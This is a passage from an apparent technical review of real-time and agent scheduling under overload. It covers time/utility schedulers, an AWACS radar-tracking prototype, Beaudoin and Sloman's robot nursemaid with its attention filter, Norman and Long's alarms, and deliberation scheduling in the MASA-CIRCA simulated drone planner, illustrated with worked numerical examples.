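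Li and colleagues attribute DASA's lead to its use of deadlines, which GUS ignores. In the first version of the alert and report example, there is time for both tasks. But the report earns about 16.7 an hour and the alert only 5, so GUS would run the report first and miss the alert. DASA would put them in deadline order and finish both.

In another simulation, with streams of 1,000 tasks, D-over earned the least value of the five schedulers. It must reject many valuable tasks to maintain its worst-case guarantee, and the random tasks never produced that worst case.

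Li and colleagues also ran four of the schedulers on a laptop with QNX Neutrino, a commercial real-time operating system. The results differed somewhat from the simulations. Locke's scheduler, which had been among the weakest with nine tasks, was among the best under heavy load with step curves and no locks. With locks, GUS did better than DASA under light load and about as well in overload. Li and colleagues suspect the reason is that GUS took less time to compute. The ranking of these schedulers seems to depend on the workload and the program code, and the evidence that they all beat simpler rules has to come from elsewhere.

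### Tracking aircraft with too little computing power

The best-documented trial involved AWACS, an American aircraft that carries a large radar. Its computer records the estimated position and movement of each object in the air as a "track", and matches new radar reports to these tracks. Clark, Jensen and colleagues, in *An Adaptive, Distributed Airborne Tracking System*, explain that the tracker in service handled reports in the order they arrived, so in an overload it never reached the last ones. Reports tend to arrive in the same order on every sweep of the radar, so whole regions of the operators' screens could go without updates for several sweeps. Operators could make the radar less sensitive to reduce the load, but they might then miss small, threatening objects. An enemy could also cause an overload on purpose.

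The team built a prototype that scheduled each matching job by a time/utility function. The aircraft's two sensors each took 10 seconds to sweep the sky, and their sweeps were 5 seconds apart. Matching a report within 5 seconds improved the data for the other sensor's next report, and after 10 seconds newer data had probably arrived. The curve therefore sloped down and dropped to zero at 10 seconds. The team used a straight line for the slope because the operating system could not handle a more complicated curve, and found its steepness by experiment.

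The starting height depended on three facts about the track:

- its importance, high or low, which could depend on an operator's choice or on the threat the object posed
- its accuracy, high or low
- its quality, a score from 0 to 7 for how much recent data the track included, which the team grouped into three classes

If the quality fell to 0, the tracker dropped the track, and finding the object again took a lot of work and might fail. The team ranked the twelve combinations by comparing two facts at a time. Tracking experts then helped turn the ranking into numbers, from 10 for an unimportant track with high accuracy and quality to 6,000 for an important track with low accuracy and quality.

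The height therefore measured a kind of urgency as well as importance. It rose when a track's quality was low, because the tracker might soon lose the track. Clark and colleagues point out that even a fairly unimportant track could have a very high value. The height measured the worth of updating the track now, which is what a scheduler needs, rather than the worth of the track itself.

The team demonstrated the prototype to AWACS operators and designers at a Boeing facility in September 1998. In a typical overload, 10 to 14 reports arrived at a time, and a third of the tracks were important. When the computer could process only about 33% of the reports, the important tracks kept almost perfect quality, and the others averaged about 4.5 out of 7. When it could process only about 10%, the tracker began to drop tracks, but only unimportant ones.

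Jensen compares these results with two simpler rules. Handling reports in order of arrival lost important tracks. Fixed priorities based on importance protected the important tracks by dropping others. The curves gave better results overall, presumably because an important track in good condition could miss an update, which left time to save an unimportant one.

This is good evidence that the curves can work in a realistic application, but it is limited. The team created the overload by tightening the deadlines, tested only one type of mission, and evaluated its own system. It also added up the values of neighbouring tracks that the computer processed together, and admitted that this might not be the best way to value a group.

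### Three objections

The most common objection is that nobody knows what utility values to use. Aguilar-Soto (2006), in *Fixed-Priority Scheduling Algorithms with Multiple Objectives in Hard Real-Time Systems*, a University of York doctoral thesis, counts this among the main difficulties of scheduling by utility. Burns, Prasad and colleagues (2000), in *The meaning and role of value in scheduling flexible real-time systems*, were surprised by how little attention researchers had given to assigning values.

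Jensen replies that experts in a field already make such trade-offs but lack a way to express them to the computer. He also calls managing priorities one of the most notoriously difficult and time-consuming parts of maintaining a system, so designers who avoid curves still face the problem. The tracker partly supports him. Its designers found twelve usable numbers, but only with considerable effort, and all twelve applied to the same kind of job. Comparing a fraud check with a newsletter is harder, because no expert in either can set the height of both curves. Jensen also said that finding a systematic way to derive the slope needed further research.

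Aguilar-Soto also objects that schedulers based on utility can't guarantee hard deadlines without heavy computation. The objection applies to GUS, which misses the alert in the example even though both tasks fit. It is weaker against schedulers like DASA that return to deadline order when all the tasks fit. In an overload, an engineer may still need a guarantee for a few critical deadlines, but a high curve only makes a critical task likely to run. Jensen accepts that the strict methods engineers use to certify aircraft software can't handle large, changing systems, and says these systems have to rely on careful design, simulation and extensive testing.

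The third objection is that the calculation uses time that the tasks need. When GUS only has to choose what to run next, its work can grow with the cube of the number of tasks, so twice as many tasks may take eight times as long. This was acceptable on the laptop, where the software that hosted the schedulers added between 10 and a few hundred microseconds and the tasks ran for about half a second on average. Jensen recommends the curves mainly for systems that respond within hundreds of milliseconds to several minutes. The same overhead could take up much of each cycle in a control loop that repeats every millisecond.

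More computation doesn't necessarily produce better decisions, either. Li and colleagues tried a version of GUS that compared every order of the two to five most promising tasks before choosing. It did no better than the simple version, and with five tasks it did worse under heavy load because the extra calculation itself took up time.

### Ranking by importance alone

Aguilar-Soto's alternative requires much less from the designer, who states only which tasks should preferably run before which others, not how strong each preference is. An algorithm called DI then looks for fixed priorities that meet every deadline and follow this ranking as closely as possible. It puts the most important task it can in first place, then the most important remaining task it can in second place, and so on.

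One example has five tasks, named a to e in descending order of importance. Running them in that order would miss deadlines. Running them in order of deadline would meet every deadline but reverse the order of importance. DI chooses the order b, e, a, d, c. No order that starts with a meets every deadline, and once b is first, only e can come second. In an example with eight tasks, DI found the best of 40,320 possible orders in 10 steps.

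DI would also handle the alert and the report correctly. It would try to put the report first, find that the alert would be late, and put the alert first instead.

In simulations, DI did better than rate-monotonic priorities at reducing delays, interruptions and variations in finishing time, and better than EDF in several cases. The results show that the method can improve a system's timing while meeting its deadlines. But Aguilar-Soto set importance in these tests by simple rules, such as ranking tasks with longer running times higher, so we can't tell from them how well the method serves goals that matter for other reasons.

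If every curve is a step, DI's preferences can't increase the total value, because any order that meets all the deadlines already earns the full amount. The preferences matter when finishing early or at regular intervals has value of its own, which is also when a curve can represent more than a deadline can.

DI offers no solution when the tasks don't all fit, and a ranking isn't always enough to decide what to drop. In the earlier overload, with a 2-hour task worth 50 and two 1-hour tasks worth 5 each, the agent did best by dropping the 1-hour tasks. If those were worth 30 each, it should drop the 2-hour task and lose 50 rather than 60. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the agent can't choose correctly without knowing roughly how much more the 2-hour task matters.

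## The robot nursemaid: goals with separate urgency, importance and insistence

The schedulers described so far examine every task before choosing one to run. This takes little computation when each task comes with its deadline, running time and value. An agent that has to work these out for itself may spend longer considering a goal than pursuing it, and meanwhile it isn't considering anything else. To study human motivation, Luc Beaudoin and Aaron Sloman at the University of Birmingham designed a program that faces this problem. Their design separates urgency from importance and adds a third quantity, insistence, which determines whether a goal gets any attention.

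### Interrupting a mind that does one thing at a time

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who asked in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) how a mind that does essentially one thing at a time can serve many needs. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had objected that computer models of thought pursued a single goal, while people nearly always have several.

Simon's first answer was a queue, in which each new goal waits until the current one is finished. A queue works if the goals together take up only a small part of the available time, and if each one arises well before it becomes critical. Hunger, for example, has to begin early enough to leave time to find food.

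But some goals need attention before their turn, so Simon added an interrupt system. Some process has to check almost continuously for pressing needs and be able to set the current work aside. A drive such as hunger or thirst grows with the time since the last meal or drink, and it generally grows faster if the body can store less of what it needs. When the drive crosses a threshold, the goal becomes "urgent" and interrupts the current work. Simon identified this mechanism with much of what we call emotion. He also saw that it could fail, because a stimulus that keeps interrupting may prevent the organism from completing its response to that same stimulus.

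In Simon's scheme, each drive has its own threshold. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) summarises Sloman's 1987 theory, which puts a filter in front of the agent's limited attention. The filter's threshold changes with what the agent is doing.

### The nursery

Sloman devised the nursery in 1986 to make these demands concrete. The babies are robots that wander between several areas, and the nursemaid is a machine outside the nursery that can't move. It has to keep as many babies as possible well, which is difficult because they can:

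- fall into the ditches around the nursery
- run out of battery charge
- fall ill, which becomes more likely if a dead baby is left nearby
- injure one another, because babies in overcrowded areas develop a tendency to hit

The nursemaid acts through nannies, simple robots that watch the babies and carry them around. Most nannies can carry only one baby at a time, and their batteries run down too. When the infirmary holds more than three babies, they all recover more slowly.

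When a nanny detects a problem, it calculates the problem's intensity by a simple rule and sends the nursemaid a signal with that number. The signal gets stronger as a baby gets closer to a ditch or as a low battery loses charge. The nursemaid has to infer other problems itself, such as a baby wandering into an area with no nanny to report it.

Solving one problem can easily cause another. Taking a baby to the recharge point may overcrowd the area around it, so the nursemaid may first have to move a different baby out.

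### Importance, urgency, cost and opportunity

Beaudoin and Sloman divide importance into two kinds. A goal has non-derivative importance if it matters to the agent in itself, and derivative importance if the agent recognises it as a means to an important end. The nursemaid cares about each baby's welfare in itself, but it cares about freeing a nanny only because the nanny can then help a baby.

They also divide urgency into two kinds. Terminal urgency is the time left before it is too late to achieve the goal at all. At a quarter to five, the goal of catching the five o'clock train has a terminal urgency of fifteen minutes. Gradual urgency relates time to how well the agent can achieve the goal, or to how much damage a delay does. Their example is a student who loses 5 points for each day a paper is late. On a time/utility curve, terminal urgency corresponds to the time left until the value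 reaches zero, and gradual urgency to the slope before that point.

Urgency does not always rise steadily. For example, sowing seeds becomes more urgent as the end of the planting season approaches, but once the season has passed, hurrying is pointless until the next one.

Beaudoin and Sloman mention a related case, in which delay changes the chance that something goes wrong. The longer you leave a bicycle unlocked, the more likely someone is to steal it, although the theft itself is all or nothing. A scheduler could still represent this as a slope by using the average loss. If the bicycle is worth 200 and the chance of theft is 1% an hour, each hour's delay in locking it adds about 2 to the average loss.

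A goal requires resources, including time to plan, and may require the agent to abandon other goals. An opportunity is a situation that reduces these requirements for one or more goals. The agent may therefore put an opportune goal first for a while, even if it is neither the most urgent nor the most important.

### Insistence and the attention filter

Working out a goal's importance and urgency takes time, so the agent needs a quicker way to decide which goals to consider. Insistence is a rough estimate of both that the agent computes very quickly. In the nursery, it comes from the intensity of the signal. If a goal's insistence is above the filter's current threshold, the goal gets the nursemaid's attention. Otherwise the nursemaid doesn't consider it for now.

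The filter's threshold rises when the nursemaid is planning for something urgent and important, and falls otherwise. This differs from preemption by priority because a goal that passes the filter doesn't automatically run. The nursemaid still has to assess the goal, and may postpone or reject it.

The filter will sometimes exclude a goal that matters or admit one that doesn't. Beaudoin and Sloman accept these mistakes to keep the filter fast. Avoiding them would require assessing each goal properly, which is the work the filter is meant to prevent. A goal can even keep getting through after the agent has considered and rejected it, since rejecting a goal doesn't necessarily make it less insistent. Sloman used this to explain some emotions. For example, someone in love may keep thinking about the other person while trying to work, although a very demanding task may keep those thoughts out.

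### An emergency and a slow problem

The following example and its numbers are invented to show how the stages fit together. The nursemaid is working out how to thin out an overcrowded area. This is a fairly minor problem, so the threshold is 3. One baby in that area has 50% of its charge left and loses 5 percentage points a minute. The intensity of its signal is 100 divided by the percentage of charge remaining. At minute 3, a nanny reports, with intensity 9, that another baby is at the edge of a ditch.

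| Minute | Threshold | Battery signal | What the nursemaid does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | Plans how to thin out the area |
| 3 | 3, then 8 | 2.9 | Suspends that plan and turns to the ditch |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | Continues the rescue |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | Considers the battery |

The ditch signal easily passes the filter. The nursemaid records how far it has got with its current plan, so that it can resume later. It sees at once that the new goal is very important and that its terminal urgency is perhaps a minute or two, so it doesn't estimate what the rescue will require. It follows a ready-made plan and orders the nearest nanny to pick the baby up. The nanny reports that it has failed because it is already carrying another baby, so the nursemaid has to find another nanny. By minute 6, the baby is safe and the filter threshold falls.

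The battery signal now gets through, and the nursemaid has time for a fuller assessment. The baby's life is at stake, and the terminal urgency is 4 minutes. The nursemaid already has to move a baby out of the overcrowded area, so it solves both problems with one journey by sending this one to the recharge point.

A fixed threshold would have done worse. A threshold fixed at 3 would have let the battery signal interrupt the rescue about 20 seconds after it began, and one fixed at 8 would have blocked the signal until minute 7.5, with only 2.5 minutes of charge left. But the variable threshold can also fail if one baby after another approaches a ditch, because it might stay at 8 or higher until it is too late for the robot to reach the recharge point.

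In Beaudoin and Sloman's illustration, the nursemaid is considering a baby with a low battery when it realises that another baby is missing. It asks all the nannies to report what they can see, then returns to the battery. While it deals with these two problems, it doesn't notice that a third baby's charge is also low.

### Subgoals and lock-holders

Derivative importance resembles priority inheritance, since in both cases a goal or task ranks higher because another depends on it. But a task that holds a lock inherits the full priority of the task it blocks. According to Beaudoin and Sloman, a subgoal of a very important goal may not be very important itself if the agent has other ways to reach the main goal.

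They give no formula, but one reasonable measure is how much the agent would lose by giving up the subgoal:

derivative importance = expected value with the subgoal − expected value without it

Suppose that saving a baby is worth 100 and that one nanny is certain to save it. If no other nanny can save it, sending this one is worth 100. If a second nanny has a 90% chance of saving it, sending the first is worth only 10 more than relying on the second.

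This also explains why full inheritance is usually right for locks. Normally only the task that holds a lock can release it, so the waiting task has no alternative. Some schedulers, such as GUS, can abort the lock-holder instead, and if aborting it is quick and harmless, letting it finish its critical section has little benefit.

However, if two nannies are both certain to succeed, sending either one has a derivative importance of 0, because the other would do. An agent that dropped every subgoal with a score of 0 would send neither, and lose the baby. It has to choose one nanny first, and sending that nanny then becomes necessary.

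Importance also combines differently from priority. If three tasks are waiting for a lock, its holder runs at the highest of their three priorities. But when three separate goals depend on one subgoal, the agent may lose all three by abandoning it, so the subgoal can be more important than any one of them.

### Goals that don't fit on one scale

Beaudoin and Sloman give two reasons to doubt the common assumption among psychologists that a mind must measure its motives in numbers to compare them.

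One is that an agent can act on facts without turning them into quantities. They describe an administrator who will not tolerate unjustified discrimination, and who opposes or tries to change any proposal found to involve it. The administrator doesn't need a number to apply this norm, though you could say that it has an infinite or very large value.

The other is that goals may serve independent concerns. One goal may be good for your health and another for your friendships. Even if you could score each goal on its own concern, the two scores would not share a scale. Goals would then be only partly ordered, so that for some pairs neither goal ranks above the other and they aren't equal either. Beaudoin and Sloman add that a common scale would make people's rankings transitive (if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C), and they say that people's rankings are not in fact transitive.

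The point about transitivity doesn't quite support their conclusion, because a partial ordering is transitive too. If people rank A above B, B above C and C above A, their goals have no consistent ordering, partial or complete. Such circular rankings might also be mistakes that a designer would not want to copy.

There is a better argument that some goals are incomparable. Suppose you can't rank a run above a visit to a friend, or the visit above the run. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better run would outrank the visit. Often, though, you still can't say which matters more. This suggests that the goals were incomparable rather than equal. The argument isn't conclusive, because someone who had a single scale but could read it only roughly would hesitate in the same way.

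Goals that can't be compared are a problem for a scheduler only when there isn't enough time for all of them. When every goal fits, earliest deadline first needs no values. In an overload, D-over and GUS have to add or compare values on a common scale. DI needs only a ranking, but the ranking must be complete.

A partial ordering can still settle some choices. Suppose an agent has time for two of three goals: an important health goal, a lesser health goal and a social goal that it can't compare with either. It can rule out pursuing only the lesser health goal and the social goal, because replacing the lesser health goal with the important one would be better. Both remaining plans include the important health goal. If no deadline forces a different order, the agent can start on that goal and choose between the other two later, when it may know more or have more time than it expected.

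The administrator's norm is easier to handle because a scheduler can treat it as a rule that no number of lesser goals can outweigh, much as engineers protect the most critical tasks on an aircraft.

The nursemaid's own filter uses numbers, comparing ditches, batteries and missing babies on a single scale of intensity. A quick filter could hardly work otherwise. This seems acceptable in the nursery, where nearly every goal concerns the babies' safety, but it would be harder to justify for an agent whose goals had little in common.

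### Alarms

Norman and Long worked out a similar filter in more detail in *Alarms* (1995). Their example is a robot that runs a warehouse. It often learns of a goal long before it should act on it, as when a customer places an order for next week. It also has goals that recur, such as restocking every Thursday. An alarm stores a goal together with an intensity that changes over time, and the agent considers the goal only when the intensity reaches a threshold that all the alarms share.

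The designer, or the agent itself, has to estimate the goal's importance, its deadline, how long the work will take, and the earliest time at which starting makes sense. In the simplest version, which Norman (1997), in *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, uses, the intensity is zero until the earliest sensible time. It then rises in a straight line until the latest start time (the deadline minus the time for the work):

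intensity at time t = importance × (t − earliest start) / (latest start − earliest start)

After that it stays level, at the full importance of the goal.

Suppose a customer will collect an order of frozen food at 10:00. The order takes an hour to prepare, the food would thaw if the robot started before 7:00, and its importance is 8. The intensity is 0 at 7:00, 4 at 8:00 and 8 from 9:00. The robot considers the order at 8:30 if the threshold is 6, but never considers it if the threshold stays at 9.

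The height of an alarm thus depends on both urgency and importance. So do the blended scores, which can't put an alert, an invoice and a report in the right order. This is less of a problem for alarms, because an alarm only brings a goal to the agent's attention, and a planner then decides what to do about it.

In Norman and Long's model, an opportunity to achieve a goal, or a danger to it, temporarily raises the intensity of the goal's alarm. The alarm also goes off sooner if the agent has already committed time to other work. If the warehouse robot has committed to 45 minutes of other work, it reads the alarm at 8:00 as if it were 8:45, when the intensity is 7. After the agent considers and adopts a goal, the intensity drops and then gradually recovers, so that the agent checks the goal again later.

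In Norman's thesis, the common threshold rises as the agent gets busier. The agent has a target rate for alarms, which is lower when more of its time is committed. The threshold rises when alarms go off more often than this and falls when they go off less often, but it can't exceed a weighted average of the importance of the agent's planned actions.

The ceiling prevents a trivial task from shutting out a vital one. In an old puzzle from AI research, Dudley has to save Nell, who is tied to a railway track as a train approaches. Norman and Long add that it is lunchtime and Dudley is hungry. Both goals are urgent, but saving Nell is far more important, so its alarm can rise much higher. While Dudley is rescuing Nell, the threshold is high and hunger doesn't distract him. If he is eating when he learns of the danger, the ceiling is low because lunch isn't very important, so the alarm about Nell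 gets through.

Norman criticises the later version of the nursemaid in Beaudoin's 1994 doctoral thesis for leaving time out of its filter. The filter depends on how busy the agent is, but it is applied to a goal as soon as the agent generates it, even if there is nothing to do about that goal for weeks. This matters less in the nursery, where a falling battery produces ever stronger signals, than for an order due in three weeks, where nothing the robot can observe will remind it when the time comes.

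### What the two projects built

In 1991 the nursemaid was a proposal that Beaudoin had begun to program. According to Norman, the 1994 thesis specified a complete agent with each part in simple form, and others later programmed parts of it. They used a toolkit that Sloman and Poli describe in *SIM AGENT*. It simulates agents in small time steps and lets the experimenter choose how fast each part of an agent runs. In one of the first experiments with the toolkit, none of which involved the nursery, a robot learned to follow the walls of a room.

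Wright and Sloman (1997), in *MINDER1*, implemented part of the design in a working agent in a simulated world. The agent could partly lose control of its attention, a state they call perturbance. This state arose from the way the agent's parts interacted, as Sloman's theory of emotion had led them to expect, and nobody had programmed it directly. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, had already used the same kind of design to explain grief. MINDER1 is good evidence that such a filter can lose control of attention, but it doesn't show whether the filter helps an agent serve more of its goals.

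Norman programmed the alarms and ran them through a simulated day in the warehouse, but without a planner or a simulated environment for the robot to act in. The threshold behaved as intended, rising to 7.5 at 11 in the morning and falling to 2.5 by 4 the next morning. At quiet times the robot considered even minor goals early, which Norman compares to boredom.

The simulation also exposed a weakness. The alarm for tidying one of the rooms had an importance of 5 and reached its full height at 2 in the afternoon. The threshold stayed above 5 until the evening, so the robot did not consider tidying the room until 8. Norman acknowledges that a deadline can pass in this way without the agent ever thinking about the goal.

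Norman defends this by saying it happens only when the agent is busy with more important and urgent work, or when many stronger alarms are competing for its attention. That seems fair for tidying a room, but a goal can be unimportant and still fit easily into the time available, like the 1-hour alert worth 5 beside the 6-hour report worth 100. If the agent had only those two goals, the threshold would probably stay low enough for it to notice the alert. On a busy day the threshold could rise above 5, and the agent would miss the alert even if it had an hour to spare. Making the alarm go off sooner would not help, because its intensity could never exceed 5.

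## Choosing what to think about: deliberation scheduling in MASA-CIRCA

The nursemaid's filter determines whether a goal gets any attention. The agent must then plan for the goals that pass, and while it plans for one, the deadlines of the others get closer. Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out that perfectly rational agents can't exist in any non-trivial environment, because choosing an action takes computation time. At best, an agent finds the action that would have been right when it started thinking, and by then it may be too late to take it.

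An agent with several goals therefore has to schedule its planning as well as its actions. Deliberation scheduling means deciding which plan to improve next, how ambitious an improvement to attempt, and how long to spend on it. In *Deliberation scheduling for problem solving in time-constrained environments*, Boddy and Dean (1994) studied the problem for agents that share their environment with processes they don't control. *Deliberation Scheduling for Time-Critical Sequential Decision Making* distinguishes agents that finish planning before they act from agents that plan and act at the same time. The second kind needs a usable plan for each stage when that stage begins.

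*Deliberation Scheduling for Planning in Real-Time* (Musliner, Goldman and Krebsbach, 2005) describes such an agent, which flies a simulated military drone. It is called the Multi-Agent Self-Adaptive Cooperative Intelligent Real-Time Control Architecture (MASA-CIRCA).

### A controller, a planner and a manager

A MASA-CIRCA mission consists of phases, such as flying in, attacking and flying out. Each phase has its own goals and threats, and so needs its own plan. Three programs share the work:

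- The **real-time subsystem** flies the aircraft by executing the finished plan for the current phase. It reacts to each event within a guaranteed time.
- The **Controller Synthesis Module** writes the plans. It takes a description of the situation, the goals, the threats and the available actions, and searches for an action to take in every situation that could arise. It then checks formally that the plan can't lead to the failures it is meant to prevent.
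- The **Adaptive Mission Planner** manages the other two. It decides which phase the synthesis module should work on and how hard a problem to give it.

*The CIRCA Model of Planning and Execution* (Goldman, Musliner and colleagues, 1997) explains that separating planning from execution in the earlier CIRCA system frees the planner from hard deadlines, because the real-time part keeps the system safe. However, this protection covers only the threats that the current plan can handle. If the aircraft enters a phase with a poor plan, it will react promptly to some missiles and not at all to others.

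The synthesis module works on one problem at a time, and its running time varies a great deal. The manager can make a problem easier by leaving out a threat or a goal. For example, if two missile sites lie along the route, it can request a plan that destroys both, or a simpler plan that only evades their missiles. Two threats and one goal give seven combinations that a plan might cover, and a third threat raises the number to 15.

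More planning time can't always produce a plan that covers every threat and goal. The real-time subsystem has limited processing power and has to complete each reaction by its deadline, so it may not be able to monitor every threat at once. The manager then has to decide which threats or goals to leave out, as a scheduler decides which tasks to drop in an overload.

*Deliberation Scheduling Strategies for Adaptive Mission Planning in Real-Time Environments* (Musliner, Goldman and Krebsbach, 2003), an earlier version of the work, includes the manager's very short main loop, which runs the highest-priority task, reads any new messages, and repeats. Loading a finished plan into the real-time subsystem has a high fixed priority. The priority of each planning task changes with its expected benefit, its expected duration and when the aircraft will need the result.

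### What a planning step is worth

Suppose a mission has n phases. Let sᵢ be the chance of surviving phase i with the current plan, and Uᵢ the reward for completing it. The aircraft can collect a reward only if it has survived every phase up to that point, so:

expected payoff = U₁s₁ + U₂s₁s₂ + … + Uₙs₁s₂…sₙ

An early phase can therefore matter a great deal even if its own reward is zero, because every later reward depends on surviving it.

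A planning step tries to raise one of the survival chances. Its expected gain is the increase in payoff if it succeeds, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds in time. Slides by Ruml (2019), in *Beyond Cost-to-go Estimates in Situated Temporal Planning*, give a formula for this chance in a closely related problem:

chance of success = P × the sum, over each possible finishing time, of (chance of finishing then) × (chance that the deadline has not yet passed)

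Here P is the chance that the search would find a plan. Suppose P is 0.8, and a successful search takes 1, 2 or 3 minutes with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The chance that the plan will still be useful is 1 after 1 minute, 0.8 after 2 minutes and 0.4 after 3. The step then succeeds with probability 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.12), or about 0.58.

The best step also depends on what the agent will have time to do afterwards. Musliner and colleagues represent this with a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made one after another under uncertainty. In the form that Krebsbach (2006), in *Stochastic Deliberation Scheduling using GSMDPs*, gives, a state consists of the time, the current phase and the current plan for every phase. Each planning step leads to new states with known probabilities. The value V of a state S is then:

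V(S) = the largest value, over all planning steps, of (expected reward during the step + average V of the states it may lead to)

An algorithm can calculate these values by working backwards from the end of the mission. The best step in any state is the one that achieves the largest value.

### The cost of finding the best order

The number of states grows quickly with the number of phases. Krebsbach allows four levels of quality for each phase's plan, so four phases have 256 possible sets of plans and ten phases have about a million, before counting the different times at which the agent might have each set.

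Ruml's slides give a more general reason to expect difficulty. They describe an agent that divides its computing time among several searches to maximise the chance that one finds a plan in time to carry it out. If the agent knows all the deadlines, some optimal schedule gives each search a single uninterrupted block of time, but finding such a schedule is NP-hard. The problem becomes much easier if extra time on each search brings diminishing returns in a specific logarithmic sense. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) extends the problem to agents that can start acting while they search, and finding the best policy remains intractable even with known deadlines.

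An agent that calculates the best order during the mission uses time that it could have spent on planning. It might first decide how long to spend on that calculation, but this decision takes time too. Musliner and colleagues mention that some formulations of the problem lead to an infinite regress of this kind.

They therefore use two rules that take less computation. Under the greedy rule, the agent looks one step ahead and chooses the planning step that would most increase the mission's expected payoff. The discounted greedy rule is the same but gives less weight to gains further in the future.

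### An unprotected phase

This example uses invented numbers, and an invented form of the discount, to show the difference. Phase 1 begins in 1 minute, and a missile may attack as soon as it does. With its current plan, the aircraft has a 60% chance of surviving. Phase 2 begins in 3 minutes and contains a target worth 200, which the current plan has a 50% chance of destroying. One minute of planning would raise either chance to 90%. There are no other rewards or dangers.

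The expected payoff is now 0.6 × 0.5 × 200 = 60. Planning a defence for phase 1 would raise it to 0.9 × 0.5 × 200 = 90, a gain of 30. Planning the attack in phase 2 would raise it to 0.6 × 0.9 × 200 = 108, a gain of 48. Under the greedy rule, the agent plans the attack, and the aircraft enters phase 1 a minute later without a better defence.

Yet the agent could have planned both, the defence in the first minute and the attack in the second, with a minute to spare.

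| Planning order | Chance of surviving phase 1 | Chance of destroying the target | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further planning | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60 |
| Attack first (greedy) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 108 |
| Defence first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 162 |

Suppose the discounted rule multiplies each gain by 0.7 for every minute until the phase begins. The defence then scores 30 × 0.7 = 21 and the attack scores 48 × 0.7³, or about 16.5, so the rule chooses the defence first and gets the full 162.

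The greedy rule fails in the same way as an agent that starts a long, valuable report before a short alert, even though doing the alert first would leave time for both. Discounting moves the order closer to earliest deadline first, which meets every deadline whenever there is time for everything.

The discounted rule can also go wrong for the same reason as deadline order. Suppose that planning the attack takes 3 minutes instead of 1. The agent then has time to plan only one of the two steps, and the attack has the higher payoff, 108 against 90 for the defence. The greedy rule correctly plans the attack, while the discounted rule still plans the defence and has no time left for the attack. Neither rule checks whether all the planning fits. Musliner and colleagues recognise that methods with little lookahead can miss cases like this, where the manager should start a lower-priority task early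 because its window is short or it will take a long time.

The first version of the example also shows why finding the best decision may not be worth the time. If the agent spent the first minute calculating the best order, phase 1 would begin before it had improved either plan. It could still plan the attack after that, for a payoff of 108, but the greedy rule achieves the same payoff without the calculation.

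### How the rules performed

Musliner and colleagues first compared the greedy rules with the optimum in a simplified model small enough to solve exactly. In later papers they report, without giving figures, that the greedy rule balanced the quality of its choices well against the time it took to compute them, and that discounting avoided some of its poorer choices.

In the simplified model, each planning step takes a fixed time and an aircraft achieves its goals as long as it survives. A real plan may protect the aircraft but not deal with the target, or do the reverse. Musliner and colleagues considered adding these details to the model, but finding the optimum would then have required too much computation for useful experiments. So they put the greedy rules into the actual system and compared them with each other.

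Three simulated aircraft flew the same mission, which had a 30-second takeoff followed by ingress, attack and egress phases of 120 seconds each. Each phase after takeoff had three possible missile threats. One had a 40% chance of destroying an aircraft whose plan did not cover it, and the other two each had a 50% chance. If the threats are independent, an aircraft with no defences would survive one of these phases 15% of the time and all three about 0.3% of the time.

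Reaching the ingress phase was worth 20 units, and each later transition was worth 4. The attack and egress phases each also contained one target worth 200. The aircraft had to take off as soon as they had a plan for takeoff, which took well under a second to produce, so they did nearly all their planning in the air. They did not have enough time to plan for every threat and goal.

| Aircraft | Rule for choosing what to plan | Outcome |
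|---|---|---|
| S | Shortest planning job first | Survived both missile attacks but destroyed neither target |
| U | Greedy | Survived the first missile attack; the second destroyed it |
| DU | Discounted greedy | Survived both attacks and destroyed both targets |

The listed rewards add up to a maximum of 432 units, which DU earned. S could earn only 32, because its rule ignored the value of a plan. S sometimes replaced a plan that covered both a missile and the target with one that covered two missiles, only because the new plan was next in its list.

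U failed much as the greedy agent in the example did. During the attack phase, it worked on plans for the valuable target in the egress phase and never planned for the missile that destroyed U. According to Musliner and colleagues, it had ample time to plan for both.

They also say that U earned significantly more than S. An aircraft destroyed in the attack phase would have earned only 24 units for its progress, so this can be true only if U destroyed the first target before the missile hit. In that case U earned 224, seven times as much as the aircraft that survived. The greedy rule would then have done much worse than the discounted one, but still much better than ignoring value.

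Musliner and colleagues designed the mission to show that better deliberation scheduling can greatly improve performance, and they report one flight for each rule, so this is a demonstration rather than a thorough test. DU was also lucky, because only one of the three missile types attacked, once in the ingress phase and once in the attack phase, and DU's plans happened to cover it both times. With different missiles, the same rule might have lost the aircraft. In the researchers' graph, the payoff DU could expect from its plans stays below 180 throughout the mission, far less than the 432 it earned.

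### Phases, planning times and payoffs

The manager starts with a list of phases, each with its expected length and possible threats. Many agents don't have such a list, and even when they do, someone has to decide where one phase ends and the next begins. *Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques* (2014) treats this decision as part of the problem for an agent that can hold only some of its resources at a time. The agent has to choose both how to divide its mission into phases and which resources to hold in each.

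The manager also needs to estimate how long planning will take. Musliner and colleagues got these estimates by running the synthesis module on problems with different numbers of threats and goals and recording how the chance of success rose with time. This is possible for a planner that repeatedly solves the same kind of problem, but it would be harder for an agent whose next goal may be unlike any it has planned for.

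Krebsbach later used random instead of fixed times for planning steps, phases and threats. In this version, a photograph taken halfway through the mission was worth 2 units and a safe return 1. A program calculated each policy before takeoff, and Krebsbach tested it in 1,000 simulated missions. The average reward fell when planning took longer and rose when threats took longer to strike. Longer phases helped less, because they gave both the planner and the threats more time.

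Calculating the policy before takeoff avoids spending mission time on it, but the policy can only cover phases and threats the designer described in advance. *Finding the Time to Think* takes a similar approach by training a small program to choose how long a game-playing planner, AlphaZero, should think before each move. In five environments, this did better than any fixed amount of thinking time. The training happens beforehand, so the choice takes little time. But the program chooses only how long to think, while MASA-CIRCA's manager must also choose which phase to think about. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) addresses a choice more like the manager's. A robot with a deadline must divide its computing time among several outline plans without knowing how long each will take to turn into detailed movements.

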